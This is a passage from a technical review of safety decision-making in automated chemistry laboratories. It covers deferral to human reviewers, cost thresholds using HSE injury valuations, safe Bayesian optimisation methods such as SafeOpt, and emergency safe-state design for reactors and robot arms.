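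A confidence threshold is only a rough substitute for learning when to defer. According to Lin and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag showed that common confidence-based training methods can fail to find the best combination of model and expert, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the model with deferral as an extra answer it can choose.

An inaccurate expert can also be useful if its errors can be corrected. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Subtracting the bias makes its forecasts worth requesting. The paper's method learns such corrections while it decides which experts to ask, and it allows for experts looking worse early on than they will once the correction is complete. On four streams of test data, it had a lower total cost, including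 fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

In a laboratory, this method could work for a chemist who consistently overestimates a temperature rise by 20 K. It is harder to apply to approvals and refusals, because it uses the true outcome of every decision, and nobody finds out whether a refused run would have done harm. Software that learned to discount a cautious reviewer's objections could also remove the protection the review was meant to provide.

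Sometimes the person needs more information before deciding. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of expert and the choice of information as one decision. Information is worth buying for a given expert if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a calorimetry measurement would cut the share of harmful runs that a chemist misses from 20 to 5 percent. For a tier B run with a 1 percent chance of damage, the measurement is worth 0.01 × 0.15 × $20,000, or $30, if the chemist rejects no more good runs than before.

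A reviewer can also repair a run instead of rejecting it, for example by changing the order of addition. Suppose the reviewer can repair every harmful run they catch, so that each yields the full $100. In tier A, the review threshold then falls from 0.23 to 0.14, and the software should never refuse a run without asking. In tier B, the refusal threshold rises only from 1.71 to 1.75 percent, because the harmful runs the reviewer misses cost far more than the repaired runs earn.

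A threshold on the risk p gives the best decisions only if the benefit of intervening rises with p. Lin and colleagues discuss an argument that a system should estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, because two cases with the same risk may differ in whether anyone can still fix them.

### Putting a price on an injury

The tier C figures include a price for someone's injury or death. Regulators routinely set such prices, though many people find this objectionable. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes average costs for assessing new safety measures. The November 2026 update of HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. About three quarters of this is a monetary value for the lost life, and the rest is financial. An injury that keeps someone off work for at least seven days costs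 £45,600 on average.

These are costs to society. The employer's share of a fatal injury is only £111,200. If a review costs £20 and a good run is worth £100, the review threshold is about 1 in 60,000 using the full social cost and about 1 in 3,000 using the employer's cost. A laboratory that counted only its own losses would let runs up to 20 times as dangerous go ahead without review, and its staff would bear most of the costs it left out.

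Under HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, such a calculation cannot be the only argument for a decision about risk, and nobody may use it to undermine existing standards and good practice. A laboratory could not, for instance, remove a pressure-relief valve because the formula suggested that the valve was not worth its cost.

British law also gives safety extra weight. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, an employer can reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The courts have not fixed a ratio, but one rule of thumb used by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the limit on cost at three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the limit is twice the benefit when the risk is low and ten times when it is high.

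A laboratory can include this in the threshold formulas by multiplying H by the chosen factor. With a factor of 3, the tier C review threshold falls from about 1 in 133,000 to 1 in 400,000. This makes the rule more cautious, but a valuable enough experiment could still justify any risk.

### Tolerable-risk limits

The alternative is to set a limit on the risk itself. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's now-withdrawn guide for sites with major chemical hazards, sorts risks into three regions. Sites must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, they need only follow established good practice. A risk between these two regions is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable, and this is where sites compare costs and benefits. HSE was republishing the underlying framework in 2025 and did not intend to change its principles.

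Such a limit can catch a problem that the cost formulas miss, because they apply to each run separately while the people in the laboratory face the combined risk of all the runs. Suppose a laboratory makes 5,000 tier C runs a year near the same technician, and each run's probability of killing the technician is just below the review threshold of 0.0000075. Every run passes, yet the technician's chance of dying that year is almost 4 percent. For comparison, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the annual risk of a fatal accident for a British worker as less than 1 in 100,000.

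Most runs would be well below the threshold, so the real total would be lower. But the cost rule does not limit the total, and a faster laboratory adds to it more quickly. To keep the technician's extra risk below 1 in 100,000 a year, the average risk over 5,000 runs would have to be below 2 in a billion. The laboratory could not demonstrate a risk that low with any model, so it would have to rely on barriers, distance and small quantities.

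Another version of the reject rule avoids assigning a cost to the harm. The user sets a target for the average risk among accepted cases, and the rule accepts as many cases as it can without exceeding the target. Franc and colleagues describe this as a remedy when the cost of a mistake and the cost of rejection have different units. Alternatively, the user fixes the share of cases to accept, and the rule minimises their average risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both versions, like Chow's, lead to a threshold on expected risk.

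A target for the average risk of accepted runs can let dangerous runs through. For example, if the target is 1 percent, a laboratory's proposals might fall into four equally large groups, with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 6 percent. The first three groups have an average risk of 0.87 percent, so the laboratory can accept them all. It can also accept 8 percent of the last group, chosen at random, which brings the average to 1 percent. If the laboratory added more low-risk runs, it could accept more of the dangerous ones.

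A laboratory can prevent this by limiting both the risk of each run and the total risk for the year. It can then use the cost formulas to choose among the runs that meet both limits. In tiers A and B, where most losses are financial, the formulas may be enough on their own.

### If the inputs are wrong

The thresholds depend heavily on H, and an estimate of H for a new reaction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table gives the review threshold first and the refusal threshold second.

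| Tier | H ten times lower | H as before | H ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No review; refuse above 0.87 | 0.23 and 0.58 | 0.025 and 0.18 |
| B | 0.019 and 0.14 | 0.0019 and 0.017 | 0.00019 and 0.0017 |
| C | 0.000075 and 0.0007 | 0.0000075 and 0.00007 | 0.00000075 and 0.000007 |

In tiers B and C, both thresholds move by roughly a factor of ten, which is enough to change the decision completely because the refusal threshold is only about nine times the review threshold. If H is $5 million, a tier C run with a risk of 1 in 50,000 should go to a person. The same run would go ahead without review if H were $500,000, and the software would refuse it if H were $50 million.

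Underestimating H usually costs more than overestimating it. Take the tier B run with a 1 percent chance of $20,000 in damage, for which a review is worth $29. If the laboratory estimates the damage at $2,000, it runs the experiment without a review, and the expected result is $130 worse than with one. If it estimates the damage at $200,000, it refuses the run and loses only the $29. Underestimating H can cost far more than the value of a good run, which is the most that overestimating it can cost. When in doubt, a laboratory should round H up, although this also sends more runs to reviewers. HSE also recommends testing how much a decision changes when the assumed costs change.

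The reviewer's error rate can be misleading too, because people and models often make the same mistakes. In an example from the paper on expert-conditional advice, a decision-maker is wrong 10 percent of the time when a reference expert is right and 60 percent of the time when the expert is wrong. If the expert is wrong in 20 percent of cases, the decision-maker's overall error rate is also 20 percent.

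Suppose the same rates apply to a model and a chemist who both look for harmful runs. With the linked errors, 12 percent of harmful runs would get past both, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent. The chemist's average miss rate is still 20 percent, but it is 60 percent for the runs that the model missed. Using 60 percent in the tier B formulas narrows the range in which a review is worthwhile from 0.19–1.7 percent to 0.37–0.58 percent. A reviewer adds little by reading the same incomplete record as the model, but may add a lot by checking the label on the bottle.

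A second reviewer helps only to the extent that their judgement is independent. With the original error rates, an approval multiplies the odds of harm by m/(1 − f), or 0.22. One approval reduces a 1 percent risk to about 0.22 percent, and a second, independent approval reduces it to about 0.05 percent. But if the second reviewer just follows the first, the risk stays at 0.22 percent. Lin and colleagues make the same point about groups of software agents, whose votes count as one if they are perfectly correlated.

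A person should set V, the value of a good run, for the whole campaign before it starts, and the optimiser that proposes experiments should not be able to raise it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives each possible next experiment in a self-driving laboratory a single score: expected usefulness plus information gained, minus penalties for cost and risk. With such a score, a high enough estimate of usefulness can outweigh any finite risk. The threshold formulas have the same weakness. Raising V from $100 to $10,000 makes the tier C review threshold 34 times as high. An optimiser picks the experiments it expects to be most valuable, so its picks tend to include those it has overestimated.

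## Exploring unknown conditions within a safety constraint

An optimiser gains the most information from experiments whose outcomes it cannot predict, so a laboratory that stopped every uncertain run would miss most of its discoveries.

Most of these optimisers use Bayesian optimisation: they score each candidate with a surrogate model, run the best one and refit the model. The formula for the score, such as μ(x) + κσ(x) from the first section, is called an acquisition function. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far:

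EI(x) = (μ − y_best)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (μ − y_best)/σ

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of its area below z. Suppose the best yield so far is 72 percent. Candidate A has a predicted yield of 73 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, so its expected improvement is 1.1 points. Candidate B has a predicted yield of only 65 percent, but its standard deviation is 15 points, so its expected improvement is 3.1 points. The optimiser picks B because B has a 32 percent chance of beating the record, possibly by a lot. A rule that blocked every candidate with a standard deviation above 5 points would leave only A, limiting the laboratory to gains of about a point.

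The lab can avoid this problem by modeling the hazard separately from the yield, as in the pressure example, and being cautious only about the hazard. If candidate B is a dilute solution that cannot warm by more than a few degrees, the lab can run it even though its yield is unknown.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes constrained optimisation, which requires only the final answer to meet the safety constraint and accepts violations along the way, from safe optimisation, which requires every experiment to meet it.

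### Limits known in advance

Some limits are known before the campaign starts. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, give the example of a solvent's boiling point. A reaction can run at up to 100 °C in water, but only up to 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran. Two liquids also have to fit into their container, and some combinations of reagents and conditions are too dangerous to try. Most optimisers at the time assumed every combination of settings was available, so they would have applied a range of 10 to 100 °C to every solvent.

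The team's software lets the user supply a function that marks each condition as allowed or forbidden. It draws random candidates, discards the forbidden ones and improves the rest in small steps, stopping when a step would leave the allowed region. A second version moves forbidden candidates back to the region's boundary. It therefore tends to propose experiments right at the boundary, so the boundary needs to include a safety margin. The team tested the software on mathematical functions and two simulated chemistry problems.

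An optimiser's copy of the limits can be wrong or out of date, so there should be a second check outside the optimiser. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that set up and supervised a campaign on a flow-chemistry platform. A separate program on the robot's computer compares each request with what the platform can currently do and rejects anything invalid. A technician must also certify the vial layout before any chemistry begins. The campaign raised the yield from 30 to 59 percent over five days and 23 experiments.

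### Weighting and filtering by the chance of failure

Other limits are unknown until an experiment breaks them. For these, the software can estimate the probability p(x) that a condition x meets the constraint. If the laboratory measures the relevant quantity, the probability is Φ((limit − μ)/σ), the same calculation as for the pressure in the sealed reactor. If the laboratory records only success or failure, a classifier estimates the probability. A classifier usually needs some failures before it can locate the boundary, while a measured temperature can give a warning before anything goes wrong.

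One way to use this probability is to multiply it by the acquisition score. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, developed an early version of this method for problems such as keeping a neural network within a memory limit. It is a poor rule for safety because a high acquisition score can outweigh a low chance of meeting the constraint. If candidate A has a 99 percent chance of meeting the constraint and candidate B has a 50 percent chance, their weighted scores are 1.1 and 1.6, so the optimiser still picks B. That choice may be reasonable if breaking the constraint means a film peels off, but not if it means a fire.

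The alternative is to discard every candidate whose probability is below a set threshold and choose the best of the rest. In their review, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) recommend this approach when invalid experiments are expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from.

*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) tested three thresholds on four mathematical functions, with 100 repeats of 100 evaluations each. The range in the table is from the easiest function to the hardest.

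| Minimum probability of success | Share of evaluations that failed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9–84% |
| 0.5 | 9–50% |
| 0.8 | 7–16% |

Even the strictest setting allowed far more failures than a laboratory could accept in tier B, where the maximum risk per run was 1.7 percent in the previous section's example. The team assumed that violations are inconvenient rather than catastrophic, and recommended moderate settings such as 0.5 for general use.

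### Allowing only what passes a pessimistic estimate

Safe optimisation starts from the worst plausible value of the hazard, commonly estimated as the hazard model's prediction plus two standard deviations. If a laboratory limits the temperature rise of a reaction to 60 K and the model predicts a rise of 30 K, this estimate stays within the limit only if the standard deviation is at most 15 K.

| Standard deviation | Pessimistic estimate | Decision | Probability of exceeding 60 K |
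|---|---|---|---|
| 10 K | 50 K | Allowed | 0.13% |
| 20 K | 70 K | Blocked | 6.7% |

Both rows have the same predicted rise, and the decision differs only because the uncertainty about the hazard differs. The probabilities assume that the model's errors follow a bell curve.

Using two standard deviations is a convention that doesn't account for the cost of an accident. A run whose pessimistic estimate is exactly 60 K has a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and the earlier formulas would refuse it if exceeding the limit would cause $20,000 of damage. To match the tier B review threshold of 0.19 percent, the laboratory would have to add about 2.9 standard deviations instead of two. The run in the first row would still pass, with an estimate of 59 K. The tier C threshold requires about 4.3 standard deviations, which puts the estimate at 73 K and blocks the run.

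The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It needs at least one condition that is known to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the steps, which for a hazard with an upper limit are:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower bound on the hazard for every condition, μ ± βσ.
2. Add to the safe set each condition that must be within the limit, given the upper bound at a condition already in the set.
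3. Within the safe set, find the conditions that could turn out to be the best, and those whose results could make the safe set larger.
4. Of these, run the one with the widest gap between its bounds, then update the model and repeat.

SafeOpt therefore still favours conditions whose results are uncertain, but only among those it has already classed as safe. The original version used a single function for both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to several constraints, so a laboratory could model temperature, pressure and gas separately.

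Step 2 depends on how quickly the hazard can change. A condition x joins the safe set if some condition s in the set satisfies:

u(s) + L·d(s, x) ≤ limit

Here u(s) is the upper bound at s, d is the distance between the two conditions, and L is the fastest rate at which the hazard can change. Suppose the upper bound on the temperature rise is 34 K at a set temperature of 40 °C, and each extra degree can add at most 2 K. The laboratory can then go up to 53 °C, where the rise cannot be more than 60 K. If a run at 53 °C lowers the upper bound there to 44 K, the laboratory can go up to 61 °C. If the upper bound at 61 °C is then 56 K, the laboratory can go only to 63 °C. The steps get shorter as the hazard approaches its limit.

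### Using a test run to reopen a blocked condition

The run with a standard deviation of 20 K does not have to stay blocked. Its predicted rise is only half the limit, so it is blocked for lack of data, which a safer experiment may be able to provide. If the predicted rise were 80 K, more data would probably not help.

Diluting the mixture is one option. The adiabatic temperature rise is proportional to the concentration, so at a tenth of the strength the prediction becomes 3 K with a standard deviation of 2 K. The pessimistic estimate is 7 K, and the test can go ahead. Suppose it gives a rise of 3.2 K with a measurement error of 0.5 K. Scaled back up, this is 32 K with an error of 5 K. Weighting the old prediction and the new measurement by their precision gives a new standard deviation:

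1/σ² = 1/20² + 1/5², so σ ≈ 4.9 K

The combined prediction is about 32 K and the pessimistic estimate is about 42 K, so the full-strength run is now allowed. If the test had given 5.5 K instead, the pessimistic estimate would have been about 63 K. The run would still have been blocked, but now because the reaction seemed to give off a lot of heat.

Too much dilution makes the test useless. At a hundredth of full strength, the expected temperature rise is 0.3 K, which is less than the measurement error. Scaled up to full strength, that error becomes 50 K, so the test lowers the pessimistic estimate only from 70 to about 67 K.

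The laboratory can also use a smaller amount of the mixture at full strength. This limits the harm from a wrong prediction and avoids assuming that heat scales with concentration. But because small samples lose heat quickly, the laboratory needs a calorimeter or a correction for the lost heat.

A dilute test can also miss a hazard. If a mixture warms by only 3 K, it never reaches the temperature where decomposition starts. Differential scanning calorimetry can reveal the decomposition, so the two tests complement each other. To allow for smaller differences between dilute and concentrated mixtures, the laboratory can assume a larger error. An extra standard deviation of 10 K would raise the pessimistic estimate in the example from 42 to 51 K, still within the limit.

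Software can choose such tests itself. Multi-fidelity optimisation uses a model that links cheap, approximate experiments to expensive, accurate ones, and decides which kind to run next. Wakabayashi and Otsuka cite work that tested battery electrodes in coin cells to approximate larger pouch cells. They warn that a cheap test with a weak or biased link to the real target can use up the budget without improving the search much.

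In the materials examples, the goal is to save time and money, not to prevent accidents. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes a closer precedent, a case study on a bioreactor that uses light. The method combined models of different accuracy and limited the size of each step. It converged faster and violated fewer constraints than the alternatives.

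### What the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt comes with a mathematical proof that, with high probability, it never runs an unsafe experiment. The proof requires a large enough β, the number of standard deviations in the bounds. One formula that Fiedler and colleagues discuss is:

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is an upper limit on the hazard function's norm, a measure of how large and how wiggly the function is. R describes the size of the measurement noise, γ is the most information the measurements so far could have provided, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail anywhere at any time.

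This β is often so large that the algorithm cannot explore at all, so programmers have replaced it with a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4, but the proof then no longer applies. A bound of two standard deviations is meant for a single prediction, while a campaign involves many. If the bound for each of 50 runs fell exactly at the safety limit and the prediction errors were independent, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least one run exceeded the limit.

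Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on artificial functions that suited the model well. With β set to 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. They proposed a version with a tighter formula for β. This version keeps the guarantee and still explores, but it needs a valid B.

According to Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, nobody knows how to get B from ordinary engineering knowledge. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that the search is overly cautious if B is too high and can become unsafe if B is too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

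Fiedler and colleagues' other solution, the algorithm LoSBO, does not need B for safety. It takes a measured value, adds the largest possible measurement error, and then adds L times the distance to the new condition. The surrogate model helps to choose among the safe conditions but does not determine which ones are safe. An engineer can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it by experiment is risky, because those experiments must be safe before L is known.

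Chemistry can break each of these assumptions. The most dangerous failure is an abrupt change. In the earlier example, the laboratory moved from 40 to 53 °C because each degree was assumed to add at most 2 K. If a decomposition starts at 50 °C and adds 20 K per degree, it contributes 60 K by 53 °C, and the run exceeds the limit. This could not have been predicted from the data at lower temperatures. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that even the more flexible standard models may be unsuitable near phase boundaries and degradation thresholds. A known decomposition temperature should therefore be a hard limit, and the optimiser should explore only the smooth region below it.

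The distance between two sets of conditions is also not always well defined. Two temperatures can be ten degrees apart, but there is no obvious number for the step from ethanol to acetone, so a bound on the rate of change is little help in predicting whether a new solvent is safe. Unless a chemist can justify some measure of similarity between solvents, each one needs its own safe starting point.

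The assumptions about noise may also be wrong. Runs at high temperatures can vary more than runs at low ones, and a blocked sensor can give an error far larger than the assumed maximum. A starting point can also become unsafe if a reagent ages or a new batch contains an impurity. Repeating the starting run at the beginning of each campaign would catch some of these changes.

### What laboratories have tried

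Several laboratories have used constrained optimisation, but mostly to avoid bad samples. In *Constrained composite Bayesian optimization for rational synthesis of polymeric particles* (2024), Wang, Parhizkar and colleagues made polymer particles with target sizes of 300 nanometres and 3 micrometres by spraying a solution through an electric field. Their constraint ruled out conditions that do not produce usable particles. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report that another team grew silicon films as fast as possible while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges.

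Low, Mekki-Berrada and colleagues (2024) optimized silver nanoparticle synthesis for three objectives at once, using a method designed to run fewer experiments under infeasible conditions (*Evolution-guided Bayesian optimization for constrained multi-objective optimization in self-driving labs*).

Hickman, Tom and colleagues tested an optimiser on archived data for 1,276 possible solar-cell materials, of which calculations had found only 111 to be stable. Each unstable material it chose from the database counted as a failed experiment. With a threshold of 0.5, about 75 percent of its choices were unstable, compared with 87 percent when it ignored stability. The team estimates that the threshold avoided about 180 failures, but this seems too high. Their averages imply about 39 failures in 52 attempts with the threshold and 99 in 114 without it, or about 60 fewer.

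None of these campaigns tested whether an optimiser can avoid a fire, a burst vessel or a toxic release. SafeOpt and its variants have been used more in other fields, including on robots and a particle accelerator. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* mentions the temperature of a chemical reactor, but only as an example of where safe optimisation would apply. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes safe exploration as a computational method that still needs qualified preparation and measurement before anyone applies it to an apparatus. The case for using SafeOpt to avoid chemical hazards therefore depends on its proofs and simulations.

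### What caution costs

The best conditions are often close to the limit. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* analysed many real-world benchmark problems and found that the best solution was on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs in all of them. If the best yield in the temperature example comes with a rise of 58 K, a rule of two standard deviations allows the run only once the standard deviation is down to 1 K. Reducing it that far could take many measurements, and ordinary scatter between runs might make it impossible.

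Caution can also make a search longer. In another test by Hickman, Tom and colleagues, the optimiser searched 270 possible drug molecules, some of which could not be made, for the most potent. The data were partly measured and partly predicted. With a threshold of 0.2, the optimiser examined about 22 molecules before finding the best one, and 29 percent of its attempts failed. With a threshold of 0.8, 20 percent failed, but it needed about 44 molecules. By these averages, the cautious search had about nine failures in total and the less cautious one about six. A laboratory that wants to limit the number of accidents in a campaign therefore has to consider the length of the search as well as the risk per run.

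In tier A, where a failure ruins only a sample, weighting or a moderate threshold is usually good enough. For tier B, a laboratory could use a variant of constrained optimisation that allows a fixed number of violations, such as one blocked reactor per campaign. In tier C, where a laboratory cannot risk learning from violations, it can use SafeOpt to choose the order in which to approach new conditions, but only inside hard limits that do not depend on SafeOpt's model.

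Safe optimisation may also never find the best conditions. Its goal, as *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, is to find the best point in the largest safe region that it can reach from the start. Suppose a reaction is safe below 50 °C and above 90 °C, but an unstable intermediate builds up in between. An optimiser that starts at 30 °C will not cross the gap, even if the best yield is at 100 °C. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) compared SafeOpt-type methods in simulations of a problem where the best point was outside the region they could reach. A chemist can get round this by supplying a second starting point, for example from a published procedure at 100 °C, after checking that the equipment can either heat the mixture through the dangerous range quickly enough or add the reagents when it is already hot.

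## Stopping a run that has already started

A run can pass every check in advance and still go wrong if a pump jams, a cooling hose kinks or the mixture gives off more heat than the model predicted. Each pump, heater, stirrer and robot arm then needs its own instruction rather than a general command to halt, and the right instruction depends on what the chemicals are doing.

### What to switch off and what to leave on

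In the earlier example, a pump slowly adds one reagent to a litre of mixture. Stopping the pump nearly always helps, because then only the reagent already in the flask can give off heat.

An emergency stop that cuts power to the whole bench can make matters worse, because it stops both cooling and stirring. According to a bulletin from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cooling failure is the most frequent cause of a runaway reaction, and mixer failure is another. Without stirring, heat from the middle of the flask reaches the cooled wall slowly, and liquids that don't mix well separate into layers. If someone later restarts the stirrer, the layers can react all at once.

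Some equipment also stays dangerous after it is switched off. HSE warns that the cladding of a powder drier can hold heat for a long time after a shutdown, causing residues inside to start decomposing. A laboratory oil bath also stays hot after it is switched off.

Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. If RABIT, the Hein Lab's command checker, stops an arm that is holding a volatile substance, a person could bump into the arm. For such cases, Wattoo and colleagues suggest a fail-safe response instead of simply stopping the arm.

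### Writing a safe state

The description of a safe state has to specify which devices stop, which keep running, and what measurement confirms that nothing will get worse if no one acts.

| Process | Stop | Keep running | Safe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated batch | Heater | Stirrer and cooling | The mixture is cool enough to stay stable until someone arrives |
| Continuous-flow reactor | Reagent pumps and heater | Solvent pump, unless the tube is blocked | Solvent has flushed the tube and the tube is cool |
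| Robot carrying a vial | The planned task | Gripper and ventilation | The vial is upright in a holder and the arm is clear of it |

In a heated batch, all the reagents are in the flask from the start, so there is no feed to stop. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes the typical runaway as one in which operators load the reactants at room temperature, heat them with stirring and hold the temperature, with no provision for a cooling failure. The software should turn the heater off, move it away from the flask if possible, and leave the stirrer and the cooling on.

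The safe temperature depends on how long the mixture will be left unattended. The finished mixture in the earlier example has to be below about 59 °C if nobody will look at it for 60 hours, so turning off the heater does not by itself make it safe. If the temperature keeps rising with the cooling on, the laboratory needs a second response. HSE's options include emergency cooling, a quench, a chemical that inhibits the reaction, and pressure relief. Someone has to test the quench beforehand, since quenching was more dangerous than the nitration in the fluorobenzotriazolone process.

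The safe state also has to survive a power cut. A spring can close the reagent valve and open the cooling-water valve when the electricity fails, and a battery can keep the stirrer turning.

In a continuous-flow reactor, pumps push the reagents through a narrow heated tube. If all the pumps stop, the mixture sits in the hot tube for much longer than planned. It is usually better to stop only the reagent pumps, turn off the heater and keep pumping solvent. Flushing a 10-millilitre tube with three times its volume of solvent at 5 millilitres a minute takes 6 minutes. This leaves about 5 percent of the mixture behind if the solvent mixes with it completely instead of pushing it out.

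If a tube is blocked, pumping solvent into it would raise the pressure further, so every pump has to stop and a relief valve has to open instead. The same reactor therefore needs two safe-state procedures, and the alarm has to select between them. Rising pressure at a constant pump speed points to a blockage.

A robot arm should freeze when a person is within reach or something blocks its path. Otherwise it should keep the vial upright, put it in the nearest free holder inside a ventilated enclosure, let go and move away. The gripper should stay closed if it loses power. A hot vial is still a hazard after the arm releases it, so *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), a proposed software design for laboratories, requires cooling periods, temperature limits and "safe-to-touch" checks before one device hands an object to another device or a person.

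### When the machine has to act first

If a process can become dangerous sooner than a person can respond, the automatic response must make it safe before anyone is asked. A laboratory can ask first only if:

t_detect + t_person + t_act < t_limit

The left side is the sum of the time to detect the fault, the time for a person to see the message and decide, and the time for the response to work. The right side is the time until it is too late for the response to prevent the harm, which can be well before the harm occurs.

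Suppose the cooling fails in the pump example when a tenth of the reagent is unreacted, and the pump keeps adding 1 percent per minute. If the pump stops after t minutes and no heat escapes, the mixture will eventually reach:

T = 25 + 167·(0.1 + 0.01·t)

If the pump stops immediately, this is 42 °C. It reaches 66 °C, the solvent's boiling point, when t is about 14.5 minutes. After that, stopping the pump can't keep the mixture below its boiling point. A chemist at the next bench could respond in time, but a sleeping one could not. t_person should be based on a slow response, not an average one. In Toronto, the researcher once sent no message for more than eight hours. The software should therefore stop the pump immediately and then notify someone.

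Decompositions have a similar deadline. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines the time of no return as the time a mixture without cooling takes to reach its critical temperature. Beyond that point, the mixture produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, even if the system is working again. Emergency cooling has to take effect sooner. With the same approximation as for the time to maximum rate:

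TNR ≈ (1 − 1/e)·TMR_ad ≈ 0.63·TMR_ad

The finished mixture at 100 °C had a time to maximum rate of 5.8 hours, so its time of no return is about 3.7 hours. By then the mixture is only about 12 K hotter. Restoring the cooling after four hours is too late, even though the reaction is still almost two hours from its maximum rate.

Robots have much less time. A vial that slips from a gripper 30 centimetres above the bench lands in a quarter of a second.

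Acting before asking a person is easier to justify when the action is reversible. If the alarm was false, pausing a pump delays the run by a few minutes, while a quench destroys the batch. The software can pause the pump at the first warning and quench only if the temperature is still rising as the deadline approaches. The person then has to decide whether the run may resume, which is usually less urgent than deciding whether to stop it.

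### Temperature and pressure trends

A pause of this kind has worked on the Chemputer, a synthesis robot at the University of Glasgow, which Leonov, Hammer and colleagues fitted with low-cost sensors in *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* (2024). In one test, the robot added hydrogen peroxide to a thioether, an oxidation that gives off a lot of heat. Whenever the temperature inside the flask passed a set limit, the program paused before adding more. The robot completed the addition on a 25-gram scale, ten times the original, without exceeding the maximum temperature in the published procedure.

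When the mixture was heated in the next step, the sensor recorded an uncontrolled release of heat. The program was only monitoring the temperature at this stage, and it had no feed left to pause because the addition was over. Pausing the feed, the safe state for the addition, therefore did not cover the whole synthesis.

A fixed limit can also be a poor alarm. Another test on the Chemputer used a colour sensor to detect when a reaction had ended. Fixed thresholds were unreliable because the light in the room changed, but tracking the rate of colour change worked. Temperature trends can also give an earlier warning than a temperature limit. A mixture at 40 °C and warming by 2 K a minute may need attention sooner than one steady at 50 °C.

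Measuring a trend takes time, because each reading contains some random error. If software fits a straight line to n readings taken one second apart, the standard error of the slope is:

s = σ·√(12 / (n³ − n))

σ is the random error of one reading. With an error of 0.2 K, ten readings give the slope to within about 1.3 K per minute, which is too imprecise to detect a rise of 1 K per minute. Sixty readings give it to within 0.09 K per minute. However, the line then describes the average over the past minute, so if the warming is speeding up, the estimate is about 30 seconds out of date. With 14 minutes to stop a pump, that delay hardly matters, and a long window is worth having. A faster process needs a shorter window and will have more false alarms.

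Pressure can reveal a problem that temperature does not. Heating a sealed vessel of air from 25 to 60 °C raises the pressure by only about 12 percent, plus whatever the solvent vapour adds. If the pressure doubles and the vapour cannot explain the rise, the mixture is probably producing gas. An alarm can detect this by comparing the measured pressure with the pressure expected at that temperature. It would not work on an open flask, because the gas escapes.

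### SAFE-CHEM's fallback controller

Disagreement between models is one signal available while a robot arm is running. Jones, Shahzad and colleagues used it in *SAFE-CHEM* (August 2026) to decide when a learned controller should hand over to a fallback controller.

The learned controller was an ensemble of up to 15 neural networks. For each task, the team recorded ten human demonstrations in a simulator, used software to expand them to 4,000, and trained each network on a random 1,000 of these. Fifty times a second, each network generated a movement with seven components. The arm followed the average of these movements, and the team used the variance between them to measure epistemic uncertainty.

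The team recorded the variance during successful runs and set a threshold for each component at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. To keep a brief spike from triggering a switch, the software checked a sliding window of the latest eight to ten readings, or up to 0.2 seconds, and flagged a component if at least eight were above its threshold. If more than two components were flagged at once, the fallback controller, a rule-based program, took over and worked through fixed phases of the task. It was slower than the networks, but its progress did not depend on their uncertainty.

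The robot had to lift an object, move an object between instruments (pick and place), or insert a vial into a rack. A safety failure meant dropping the object or tilting it by more than 45 degrees. The table gives the simulated results for five networks as percentages, each averaged over three sets of 100 runs.

| Task and outcome | No fallback | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
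|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, success | 83.3 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| Pick and place, success | 63.7 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 89.3 |
| Vial insertion, success | 51.7 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Vial insertion, safety failure | 21.0 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 |

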